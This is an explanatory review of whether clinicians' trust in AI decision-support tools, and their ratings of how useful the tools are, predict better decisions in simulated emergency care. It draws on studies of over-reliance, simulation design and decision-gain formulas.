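# Whether clinicians' trust in AI tools and their ratings of usefulness predict better decisions in simulated emergency care

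## Clinicians' opinions of an AI tool and the quality of their decisions

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock et al., 2020) dates the first such systems to the 1980s and describes them as now common inside electronic medical records. Researchers who test the newer systems, built on artificial intelligence (AI), collect evidence on how well clinicians decide with the tool and on what they think of it. Opinions are much easier to collect, but few studies have data that could show whether they predict how good the decisions are.

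In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 35 clinicians through recorded cases much like the following and collected both their decisions and their opinions. Paramedics bring a child hurt in a car crash to a children's hospital, and a trauma doctor has about two minutes to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion. As the team calls out its findings, a screen beside the vital-signs monitor shows the child's age, how the injury happened, which readings are abnormal and which are getting worse. When the examination ends, the screen adds a risk estimate and a recommendation for or against blood. Afterwards, somebody asks the doctor whether the screen helped.

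### Terms for opinions and terms for behaviour

The screen is a form of clinical decision support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists alerts, order sets, patient data summaries and diagnostic support among the forms it takes. US law exempts such software from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. One is that the software should let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation. This condition protects patients only if clinicians actually review that basis.

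An AI feature is one separable part of a tool. The trauma screen has three features: the running summary of findings, the risk estimate and the recommendation. An explanation of the recommendation would be a fourth. A doctor can rely on the summary and ignore the recommendation, so a single rating of "the tool" combines the doctor's opinions of both.

Trust here means a clinician's stated willingness to rely on a tool. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, but questionnaires differ in what they include. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, averaged three answers on a seven-point scale: how much the clinician trusted the recommendation, how transparent it seemed, and how likely the clinician was to act on it. Because the last item measures intended behaviour, such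 a score will tend to match actual behaviour somewhat better than a measure of belief alone would.

Perceived utility is how useful a clinician says a tool or feature is. The doctor may call the summary very useful because it spared her asking for the blood pressure twice. Her rating accurately reflects the effort she saved, but it doesn't show whether she made the right decision about whether to give blood. Perceived robustness is how far she believes the tool will stay correct when data are missing, noisy or unusual. For example, it includes whether she thinks the recommendation still holds if the blood-pressure cuff slips off a struggling toddler and the reading drops out. One surgical resident in the trauma experiment worried that a summary could draw attention away from whatever nobody had yet reported.

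Acceptance means choosing what the AI advised, whether or not the advice was right. If the AI recommends blood and the doctor orders it, she has accepted the advice, even if she had already decided to order it. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found 18 that measured what clinicians did with advice. Eight of those counted agreement with the AI, and seven counted changes of mind after clinicians saw its advice. Changes of mind are better evidence that the advice had any influence.

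Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a doctor transfuses a child who does not need blood because the AI tool recommended it. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It can be seen only over a series of cases that includes some wrong advice, because a doctor who accepts every recommendation appears to have good judgment as long as the tool is right.

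### Decision gain

Decision gain measures what the tool does for the decisions themselves. It is the share of correct decisions with the AI minus the share without it, on comparable cases:

decision gain = (correct ÷ total, with AI) − (correct ÷ total, without AI)

Suppose three doctors each judge 20 recorded cases of children without the screen and 20 comparable cases with it. The screen's recommendation is right in 15 of the cases where it is used and wrong in 5. The only options are blood or no blood, so a doctor who rejects the recommendation decides correctly if it was wrong and incorrectly if it was right.

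| | Correct without AI | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct with AI | Decision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 points |
| Doctor B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 points |
| Doctor C | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 points |

Doctor B accepts every recommendation but improves less than Doctor A, who accepts 13 of 20. Doctor C handles the advice as Doctor A does but doesn't improve, because she already performed as well alone as she and Doctor A do with the tool. Acceptance therefore can't be used to measure how much a tool improves decisions, and appropriate reliance can't either unless we also know how well the clinician performs without the tool.

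In a simulation, the gain from an AI tool depends in good part on how often the experimenters make its advice wrong. In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues had 34 senior medical students diagnose patients from a short history and a chest X-ray. The students were right 60% of the time without AI, 81% with correct AI findings and 49% with incorrect ones. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the overall gain is 0.81*p* + 0.49(1 − *p*) − 0.60, or 0.32*p* − 0.11. Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, which gives a gain of 5 percentage points. An AI that was right three times in four would give 13 points, and one that was right in fewer than about 34% of cases would lower accuracy. This calculation assumes that students would treat the advice the same way whatever its error rate, which is doubtful, since people who meet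 fewer errors probably check less.

### Three questions under one claim

"Clinicians trusted the tool and did better with it" can be an answer to three different questions, and each needs its own comparison.

To test whether clinicians rate highest the features that help them most, a researcher can average the ratings of the summary and of the recommendation, measure how much decisions improve on average with each, and check whether the order matches. It did not match in an early experiment outside medicine, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Online workers judged whether fat made up more than a given share of a plate of food, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. For half the plates, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised. For the other half, it showed four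 plates it had identified as similar. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. Because these were lay people judging photographs of food, the result suggests only that the same mismatch is possible in emergency medicine.

Whether the clinicians who trust an AI tool most also improve most when using it is the least studied of the three questions. Answering it requires a trust score and a measure of improvement in decisions for each clinician. Eleven of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed recorded clinicians' attitudes to AI before they used it, and none of the eleven tested whether those attitudes affected performance. Several instead tested whether attitudes were linked to accepting the AI's advice. In two of them, clinicians with negative attitudes agreed with the AI less often, which would reduce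 their improvement if the advice was good and increase it if the advice was bad. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

Comparing each clinician's ratings across cases can show whether they trust correct advice more than wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues had 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, judge 21 written cases each and rate their trust in every recommendation before learning whether it was correct. Trust was about 0.8 points lower, out of seven, for wrong recommendations. But the clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), so their decisions only partly reflected their lower trust. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong, a far worse record than a hospital would knowingly tolerate, and participants gained or lost points after every case, which should have made them warier than usual.

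A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Every trauma doctor might rank the recommendation above the summary, and the recommendation might produce the larger average gain, while the doctors who like it most gain no more than the sceptics because they also follow it when it is wrong. A hospital can use the comparison across features to choose between two displays, but would learn little from it about which doctors to train or whether anyone will notice the next bad recommendation.

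### How researchers simulate an emergency and mark the answers

Apart from surveys, nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings and 2 in working clinics. The main reasons for using simulation, according to Lyell and colleagues, are that it puts no patient at risk, gives the researcher far more control, and allows tests of wrong advice that would be unethical on real patients. These reasons are all stronger in emergencies, when researchers cannot give a doctor false advice about a bleeding patient. Researchers also cannot see what a doctor who used an AI tool with a real patient would have decided without it. In a simulation, every doctor can assess the same patient, with or without the tool.

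The AI is often simulated as well. Researchers write the advice themselves and present it as coming from a computer, so they know which recommendations are wrong and can choose where they appear.

The cheapest format is the vignette, a written case used in place of a real patient. Choudhury and colleagues had ChatGPT draft theirs from a diagnostic textbook, checked the diagnoses against the book, and asked a physician to finalise the reference answers. Such answers are only as good as the textbook's match with clinical practice. Vignettes can also include images, as in the chest X-ray study, where a radiologist validated the cases and diagnoses.

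Timed video cases add time pressure. In the trauma experiment, a voice read out the paramedics' report and the examination findings for 73 to 108 seconds, and participants had 30 more seconds to finish. The cases came from real children, but the treatment a child received is a poor guide to whether that child needed blood, because hospitals transfuse some patients unnecessarily and others die before the blood reaches them. Two physicians therefore read each chart independently, and the researchers dropped the four cases on which they disagreed. For brain surgery, Mastrianni and colleagues counted whatever treatment the child had received as correct. The dropped cases may be the ones where a doctor would most want help, and an answer key based on past treatment will include any mistakes made in that treatment.

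The most elaborate format is a physical suite with a mannequin. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors one at a time in a mock ward with a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse from a script. A screen proposed drug and fluid doses for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nobody knows the best dose for a given sepsis patient, so the researchers labelled advice unsafe when it meant extreme under- or overdosing. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those who asked for senior help, and also 29% of the safe ones. These results help show whether doctors relied on the AI appropriately, but without known correct doses they can't show whether it improved their decisions.

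The doctors in the mock ward had no time limit and took roughly seven minutes a patient, so the online trauma cases came closer to the pace of an emergency, though they were less physically realistic. The online cases were also easier to staff, since in-person simulation needs doctors on site. Some teams do build physical or hybrid simulations around true emergencies. *Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a randomised trial of a decision aid in one such simulation.

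### Ratings as a cheap substitute

Measuring whether an AI tool improves decisions takes an answer key, a comparison without the AI, and hours of scarce staff time, while a questionnaire takes minutes. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) looked at how 20 studies had evaluated such tools for emergency departments. Eight studies tested the tools live or prospectively, seven tested them only on past records, four asked people what they thought, and one used simulation.

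*DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) measured users' opinions of an AI assistant in a five-day pilot with 29 doctors and medical students. It reports a net promoter score of 81.2, which is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not. Only 16 participants answered that question, and nobody independently checked whether the assistant's replies were accurate. The paper states that its figures reflect perceptions and not clinical impact, but readers are more likely to repeat the score than this caveat.

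Clinicians' opinion of a tool may not match its effect on their accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a test with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. They rated their trust in the tool 5.18 out of 7 and became significantly more confident in their decisions, but their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve. With only 16 people, a real improvement could easily have gone undetected, so the result does not prove the tool useless, but the trust score is not evidence that it helped.

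*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 43 non-profit US health systems, 72% of which named reducing staff burden and improving satisfaction among their top two goals for AI. For software that drafts a doctor's notes, satisfaction is close to being the purpose, and asking doctors is the right way to measure it. A transfusion recommendation is meant to improve a treatment decision, and satisfaction doesn't show whether it does. Yet the survey's success figures, for diagnostic tools as well as note-taking software, were the health systems' own impressions. Uptake, which 74% of the systems always tracked, would be just as high if doctors were following a tool's wrong recommendations.

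## What clinicians' trust and usefulness ratings respond to

A clinician's rating of an AI tool can predict better decisions only if it depends on something that affects whether decisions are correct. Much of what influences ratings, such as the number of clicks a tool requires, is unrelated to how often its advice is correct. Other influences give some information about accuracy, but how much depends on what the clinician already knows and can check.

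### How researchers collect the ratings

Most studies ask clinicians how far they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, users reported each day whether the assistant had saved them time (average 4.27) and whether it had helped them improve their clinical decisions (4.16). The second question gave finding information as one example of such help, so a doctor who found a guideline quickly and then did what she would have done anyway could truthfully agree.

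Trust-in-automation questionnaires combine several statements into one score. A widely used one, from Jian and colleagues in 2000, has 12 statements about automated systems in general, some expressing confidence and others suspicion. The System Usability Scale has ten statements about how easy a product is to use and learn, and researchers convert the answers to a score from 0 to 100. A tool that is easy to use can score very well on this scale even if its advice is wrong.

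| Method | Sample item or task | What it captures | What it can't capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement scale | "AI improves accuracy of decisions" | General opinion, cheaply and from many people | Whether any decision improved |
| Trust-in-automation questionnaire | "I am wary of the system" | Confidence and suspicion | Whether the tool deserves either |
| System Usability Scale | "I thought the system was easy to use" | The effort of operating the tool | Whether its output is correct |
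| Ranking | Put nine analyses of a case in order | Preferences among options that might all score 4 out of 5 | How far apart the options are, or whether the best is good enough |
| Interview | Talk through a mock alert | Reasons, including ones the researcher had not thought of | How common a view is, or whether people act on it |

Scores with different names can also come from the same answers. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) scored perceived usefulness from six statements and beliefs about trust from three. Two of the three trust statements, on whether AI is reliable and whether it complements expertise, also counted towards usefulness. The two scores would therefore tend to rise and fall together even if clinicians saw trust and usefulness as separate.

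More specific questions avoid some of this. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated a tool's summary of a patient's notes separately from its treatment recommendation. They judged the summary's accuracy against the full notes, but could only say whether they agreed with the recommendation and how confident they were that it was right.

### Patient acuity and the Emory survey

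Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, in early 2025 and interviewed 11. Of the 57, 39 worked in intensive care and 13 in emergency departments. For stable patients on an ordinary ward, 43 of the 57 (75%) somewhat or strongly trusted AI recommendations, compared with 47% for ward patients who were getting worse and 44% for both critically ill patients and undiagnosed emergency patients. Trust was lower for each of these three groups than for stable patients, by far more than chance would explain, but did not differ reliably among the three.

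The clinicians were describing their attitudes to AI in general, not to a particular tool, and nobody scored any decisions. They may be right that AI does worse on a patient without a diagnosis. They may also have been thinking about the consequences of a mistake, which would lower their trust in an accurate tool as much as in a poor one. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Darla and colleagues suggest testing a rollout that starts with low-acuity patients, where trust is highest, and moves on to sicker ones. This order would match clinicians' comfort, but a hospital would need to know how much AI improves decisions for each group of patients to tell whether it also matched the benefit. Their own interviews give some reason to doubt that it would. Five clinicians who talked through a case of septic shock were sceptical of AI help with routine first steps, such as the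 initial fluids, but more receptive to help with harder choices later, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but clinicians may want help most in the situations where they say they trust AI least.

### Understanding, agreement, workflow and training data

In the Emory survey, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The survey did not compare tools that were easier and harder to understand, so the 79% reflects what clinicians say affects their trust.

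Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses alerts predicting that a patient would deteriorate, with explanations from two different methods. In one case, only one of the methods identified the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. The participants were not very concerned by such discrepancies as long as the alert itself was accurate. They valued explanations most before they had experience of a tool, which makes sense if an explanation stands in for a track record, but this does not show that explanations improve decisions. Every alert in the exercise was also correct, so it could not test whether a poor explanation would have made the participants suspicious of a wrong alert.

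Clinicians also trust advice that fits their own reasoning. Rahman and colleagues heard this in interviews, and 84% of the Emory clinicians rated alignment with clinical judgement as important for adopting a tool. Agreement is real evidence that the advice is right, but its strength depends on how good the clinician is. Suppose a doctor choosing between blood and no blood is right in a share *c* of cases on her own, the AI is right in a share *a*, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

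*a*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)]

Doctor A in the earlier example was right 60% of the time alone, and her AI was right 75% of the time. The AI is right in 82% of the cases where they agree and 67% of the cases where they disagree. If she trusts it only when it agrees with her, she rejects advice that is right two-thirds of the time, and the AI can't correct any of her decisions, because it can do that only when they disagree. Doctor C was right 80% of the time alone. When she disagrees with the same AI, it is right in only 43% of cases, so her distrust is justified. In practice, some cases are hard for both the doctor and the AI, so their errors will overlap and agreement will be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

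Workflow matters to clinicians at least as much as any of this. When the Emory clinicians rated the importance of six factors in adopting AI, not disrupting work scored highest, averaging 4.47 out of 5. Positive patient outcomes came second at 4.35, a gap too small to mean much among 57 people. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians, 15 of whom worried that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention. One did not want to stare at a phone while talking to a patient. These concerns are separate from whether the AI's advice is right, but it is reasonable to include them in a usefulness rating because a tool that people avoid can't improve their decisions, however accurate it is.

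The evidence on how clinicians respond to knowing how a model was trained comes only from interviews. An intensive care physician at Emory worried about colleagues treating AI advice as golden without knowing what data the model had learned from. Nine of the 25 ambulance clinicians brought up bias, and one paramedic pointed out that the textbook signs of a heart attack came from studies of men. Clinicians could learn a lot about a model's accuracy from knowing its training data. For example, a doctor who learns that a transfusion model was trained on adults has good reason to doubt its advice on a toddler. But neither team compared clinicians who were told about the training data with clinicians who weren't, so there is no estimate of how much this knowledge changes their ratings.

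### The label "AI" and fluent writing

Researchers can measure the effect of the label "AI" by attaching different labels to the same advice, but the findings conflict. Psychiatrists in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* preferred support from a human. Physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from AI than from a human radiologist. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed had produced them.

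Expertise may explain part of the conflict. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an epocrates synopsis of a journal article, reports that 75% of studies of algorithmic advice find an aversion to it, and that the aversion is strongest among experts. In the DR. INFO pilot, users with more years of practice also tended to give lower ratings for decision support (a rank correlation of −0.38 among 26 people, just short of statistical significance). Clinicians may also be tired of the term "AI". Eight of the 11 Emory interviewees preferred a mock alert that didn't mention it, although the alerts they compared differed in other ways too.

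The label adds error to a rating whether it raises or lowers it. If the advice is identical under both labels, any difference between the two ratings is unrelated to the advice's accuracy.

The effect of fluent writing on ratings is harder to isolate. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study of 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts generated by OpenAI's language model GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made false claims backed by plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of 40 true abstracts and 23 of 40 false ones. Their accuracy ratings averaged 3.15 for the true abstracts and 2.88 for the false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstracts they said they would act on had scored higher for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar.

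Yesil attributes the result to polished prose. The study doesn't directly test that, because the true and false abstracts were almost equally polished, with grammar scores of 3.40 and 3.43. Measuring the effect of polish would require a clumsily written version of the same claims. The results do suggest that when all the writing is good, doctors' impressions of accuracy are a poor guide to which claims are true. But with only 20 doctors, the study could have missed some real ability to tell true claims from false ones. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reported a similar result with mostly lay readers, who found low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers and were inclined to follow the AI's advice.

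### Perceived robustness

Ambulance staff often work with poor data, and they distinguish between a tool that is inaccurate in general and one that would fail in their conditions. Hou and colleagues found that 19 of 25 were concerned about general accuracy, including invented answers. Ten worried about data entered incorrectly, seven about data that was incomplete or missing context, and seven about lost connections and system failures. One emergency medical technician listed "bad lighting, bad audio, combative scene" as conditions in which an AI would misread the situation. Emergency departments have similar problems with data, and an emergency physician at Emory complained about the amount of garbage in recorded vital signs.

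Clinicians can notice some of these failures much more easily than others. A dropped connection is obvious to everyone in the ambulance, and one participant predicted that nobody would take the tool out again after a single such failure. But if a paramedic leaves out a vital sign, the tool may produce a recommendation that looks exactly like a good one. Ratings of robustness after a period of use will therefore tend to reflect the visible failures, while the hidden ones are more likely to lead to over-reliance.

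The staff probably know better than the developers how often a blood pressure cuff slips or a history turns out to be wrong. But they usually don't know what the model does when this happens. It might fill the gap with an average value, return no result, or carry on as if nothing were missing. Their opinions about robustness therefore combine good knowledge of the data with guesses about the software.

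Questionnaires seldom include direct questions about robustness. The Emory survey had one statement on whether AI provides reliable insights, and Darla and colleagues counted the answer towards both usefulness and trust. The questionnaire by Jian and colleagues covers reliability and dependability, but both count towards a single trust score. Some scales measure reliability separately. Madsen and Gregor's scale, published in 2000, has a set of statements on perceived reliability, including one on whether the system responds in the same way under the same conditions. That statement doesn't cover robustness, which concerns what happens when the conditions change.

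Researchers would do better to ask clinicians about a specific failure, such as whether the tool's recommendation would still be right if the blood pressure were missing. They could then delete the blood pressure from the case, run the tool again and mark the clinician's prediction right or wrong, which they can't do with a reliability rating of 4 out of 5.

### Physicians' judgements and benchmark results

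Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, compared physicians' opinions of six language models with the models' measured accuracy. Senior physicians wrote nine cases. For each case, the six models and three physicians of differing expertise questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis and principles of treatment. The researchers rewrote all the answers in a uniform style, which removed most of the influence of fluent writing. Another 37 physicians scored the answers on seven qualities and ranked the nine answers to each case they were given. The researchers had first tried plain overall scores, but these were tiring to give and depended on the order in which the answers appeared.

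The researchers then estimated how much each quality contributed to the rankings and combined the seven scores into one measure of perceived capability. They compared this measure with each model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real clinical cases, counting only the model's first diagnosis. Physicians generally saw the more accurate models as more capable. A smoothed curve through the results had an *R*² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but a flexible curve can pass close to six points even when the true relationship is much looser. The curve also flattened at the top, so the same improvement in accuracy made less difference to physicians' opinions when a model was already good. If that pattern is real, a hospital could use ratings to reject a weak model, but they would be little help in choosing between two strong ones.

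Some of the mismatch between the physicians' rankings and the benchmark reflected good judgement by the physicians. Their rankings depended most on whether an answer would be acceptable in practice (weight 0.58). The logic of the questions put to the patient (0.44) and the accuracy of the diagnosis (0.36) mattered less, though these two weights are too close to rank with confidence. One physician objected to a model that recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, whose heart could not have coped. A benchmark that counts only correct diagnoses would not penalise that advice.

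The raters also saw reference answers for the diagnosis and treatment beside each response, which clinicians don't have at work. With those answers, their opinions followed accuracy fairly well. The German doctors, who had no reference, gave true and false abstracts almost the same accuracy scores. The clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, who also had no reference, fell in between, trusting wrong recommendations a little less than right ones. A doctor deciding whether to transfuse a child has no reference answer either. She can compare the advice with her own judgement and with the patient, and how much her trust reveals about the advice's accuracy depends largely on how good that judgement is.

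## How trust turns into better or worse decisions

Trust can change a decision only when the clinician and the AI disagree, and the change helps the patient only if the AI is right. Over many patients, the AI improves a clinician's decisions if switching to its answer corrects more errors than it introduces.

### A formula for decision gain

Suppose a clinician makes a yes-or-no decision, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. If she and the AI are both right or both wrong, they have given the same answer, and we can assume she keeps it. If the AI is right and she is wrong, switching to its answer adds a correct decision. If the AI is wrong and she is right, switching loses one. Her decision gain is therefore

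gain = P(AI right, clinician wrong) × *s*₁ − P(AI wrong, clinician right) × *s*₂

Each P is the share of all cases in which that combination occurs. The chance that she switches to the AI's answer is *s*₁ when the AI is right and she is wrong, and *s*₂ when the AI is wrong and she is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation for the accuracy of a person who receives AI advice. Subtracting the person's accuracy without advice gives the same formula.

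Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the clinician is right in a share *c*, and their errors are unrelated. The probability that only the AI is right is then *a*(1 − *c*), and the probability that only the clinician is right is *c*(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 75% of the time and the clinician 56%, these are 0.33 and 0.14. A trusting clinician who switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, whichever side is right, improves her accuracy by 0.33 × 0.6 − 0.14 × 0.6, or 11.4 percentage points. A selective clinician who accepts 40% of the useful corrections and 10% of the harmful ones switches much less often but improves slightly more, by 0.33 × 0.4 − 0.14 × 0.1, or 11.8 points.

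The same habits have very different results for clinicians who are more accurate on their own:

| Clinician's accuracy alone | AI right, clinician wrong | AI wrong, clinician right | Gain if trusting (*s*₁ = *s*₂ = 0.6) | Gain if selective (*s*₁ = 0.4, *s*₂ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 11.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 75% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0 points | 5.6 points |
| 85% | 11.3% | 21.3% | −6.0 points | 2.4 points |

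When the two switching rates are equal, the formula reduces to *s*(*a* − *c*). So a clinician who can't tell right advice from wrong gains only if the AI is more accurate than she is, and more trust makes the gain or loss larger. If she is 56% accurate on her own, she would do best to accept all the advice, which would raise her accuracy by 19 points, but if she is 85% accurate, she would do best to ignore the tool.

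The table assumes that the clinician's errors and the AI's are unrelated, but some patients are hard for both. If the clinician with 56% accuracy and the AI are both wrong in 18% of cases, rather than the 11% expected from unrelated errors, the AI is right and she is wrong in 26% of cases, and the reverse happens in 7%. The trusting clinician still gains 11.4 points, because her gain depends only on the difference in accuracy between her and the AI. The selective clinician's gain falls to 9.7 points, because there are fewer errors for the AI to correct. Which clinician gains more therefore depends on how much the AI's mistakes overlap with the clinician's.

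### Trust and the two switching rates

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both switching rates in 223 dermatologists. For each of 24 pictures of skin lesions, the doctors gave a rating on a slider from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then move the slider. The researchers had the AI give wrong ratings on five of the pictures and told the doctors that it was about 80% accurate. Afterwards, the doctors rated their trust in the AI.

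| Doctor's first answer and the AI's advice | Cases | Changes between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 corrected (10.0%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 569 | 82 spoiled (14.4%) |
| Both right or both wrong | 3,399 | 9 changed (0.3%) |

The formula fits these counts well. Subtracting the 82 spoiled answers from the 139 corrections gives 57 extra correct decisions out of 5,352, a gain of 1.1 percentage points. Including the nine changes in the last row lowers the gain to 1.0, matching the reported average improvement. That there were only nine such changes also supports the assumption that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it. The errors of people and the AI overlapped somewhat. Both were wrong in 10.2% of cases, compared with the 7.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. Küper and colleagues counted any slider position near the middle as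 wrong, so some of the "wrong" answers expressed doubt.

Doctors who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. The reported slopes appear to be per point of the five-point trust scale. If so, each extra point of trust would mean about 5 percentage points more switching to right advice and 7 more to wrong advice. Switching would have helped in 26% of cases and hurt in 11%, so an extra point of trust would raise accuracy by 0.26 × 5 − 0.11 × 7, or roughly half a percentage point. This estimate is rough because it applies the average mix of cases to every doctor, but it suggests that a doctor at the top of the scale would gain only about two percentage points more than one at the bottom, even though the AI was much more accurate than most of the doctors.

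Berger and colleagues separate a person's general willingness to take advice from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. They borrow the measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people pick out a signal from noise:

ability to tell right from wrong: *d*′ = *z*(*s*₁) − *z*(*s*₂)

reluctance to take advice: *−½*[*z*(*s*₁) + *z*(*s*₂)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The trusting clinician in the example switches equally often in both situations, so her *d*′ is 0, while the selective clinician's is about 1.0.

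A trust questionnaire probably measures clinicians' willingness to take advice much better than their ability to judge it. Suppose the selective clinician becomes more willing to take advice and now accepts 70% of the useful corrections. If her ability to judge advice (*d*′) stays the same, she also accepts 31% of the harmful corrections. This increase in trust raises her gain from 11.8 to 18.8 points if she is 56% accurate on her own, but lowers it from 2.4 to 1.3 points if she is 85% accurate.

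People's actual ability to tell right AI advice from wrong seems to be low. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, four of them medical and the rest on tasks such as spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, they accepted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.4. Weaker performers did not consistently take more advice than stronger ones, although they had more to gain from it.

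### Predicting acceptance and predicting gain

The review of 45 studies by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians' attitudes influenced whether they accepted AI recommendations in 10 of the 11 studies that examined this. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. The reviewers also concluded that clinicians often could not reliably tell right advice from wrong. These findings imply that clinicians who place high trust in an AI tool can be less accurate with it than without it if the tool is wrong often enough.

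The 10 out of 11 count combines quite different studies. Some measured trust in AI, others measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability, and several inferred attitudes from whether clinicians accepted advice more readily when they believed it came from a human. The count also doesn't measure how strong the link is. Among the dermatologists, trust explained about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's rating. Outside medicine, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice, equivalent to 18% of the variation.

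Even a perfect prediction of how often clinicians accept AI recommendations would not show how much their accuracy improves, because acceptance includes cases where the clinician already agreed with the AI. The clinician in the example, who is right 56% of the time alone, agrees with her AI in 53% of cases before she changes any answers. The trusting version of her ends up accepting 81% of recommendations and the selective version 68%, but their accuracy improves by almost the same amount. If the trusting clinician were instead right 85% of the time alone, her acceptance would rise to 87% because she and the AI would agree more often, but using the AI would lower her accuracy by 6 points instead of raising it by 11.4. A hospital that tracked only acceptance would therefore see a higher rate for the clinician whose decisions got worse.

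People who accept an AI's advice equally often can differ widely in accuracy. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who follow an AI's advice exactly as often as it is right could have any accuracy from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. The range narrows as they follow more of the advice, and people who follow all of it are exactly as accurate as the AI.

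In the review by Jackson and colleagues, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did, or found it less helpful, in four of the five studies that compared their attitudes. Experts also accepted less of the AI's advice in five of the ten studies that compared acceptance. Their scepticism may be well placed, because they usually make fewer errors for an AI to correct. But if less skilled clinicians trust the tool more and have more room to improve, trust will appear to predict improvement even if changing a clinician's trust would not improve her decisions. A study of whether trust predicts improvement therefore needs to account for how accurate each clinician is without the AI.

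Few studies collect the data needed to show how trust affects decisions. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own reports and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness. They warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence that clinicians are relying on AI appropriately.

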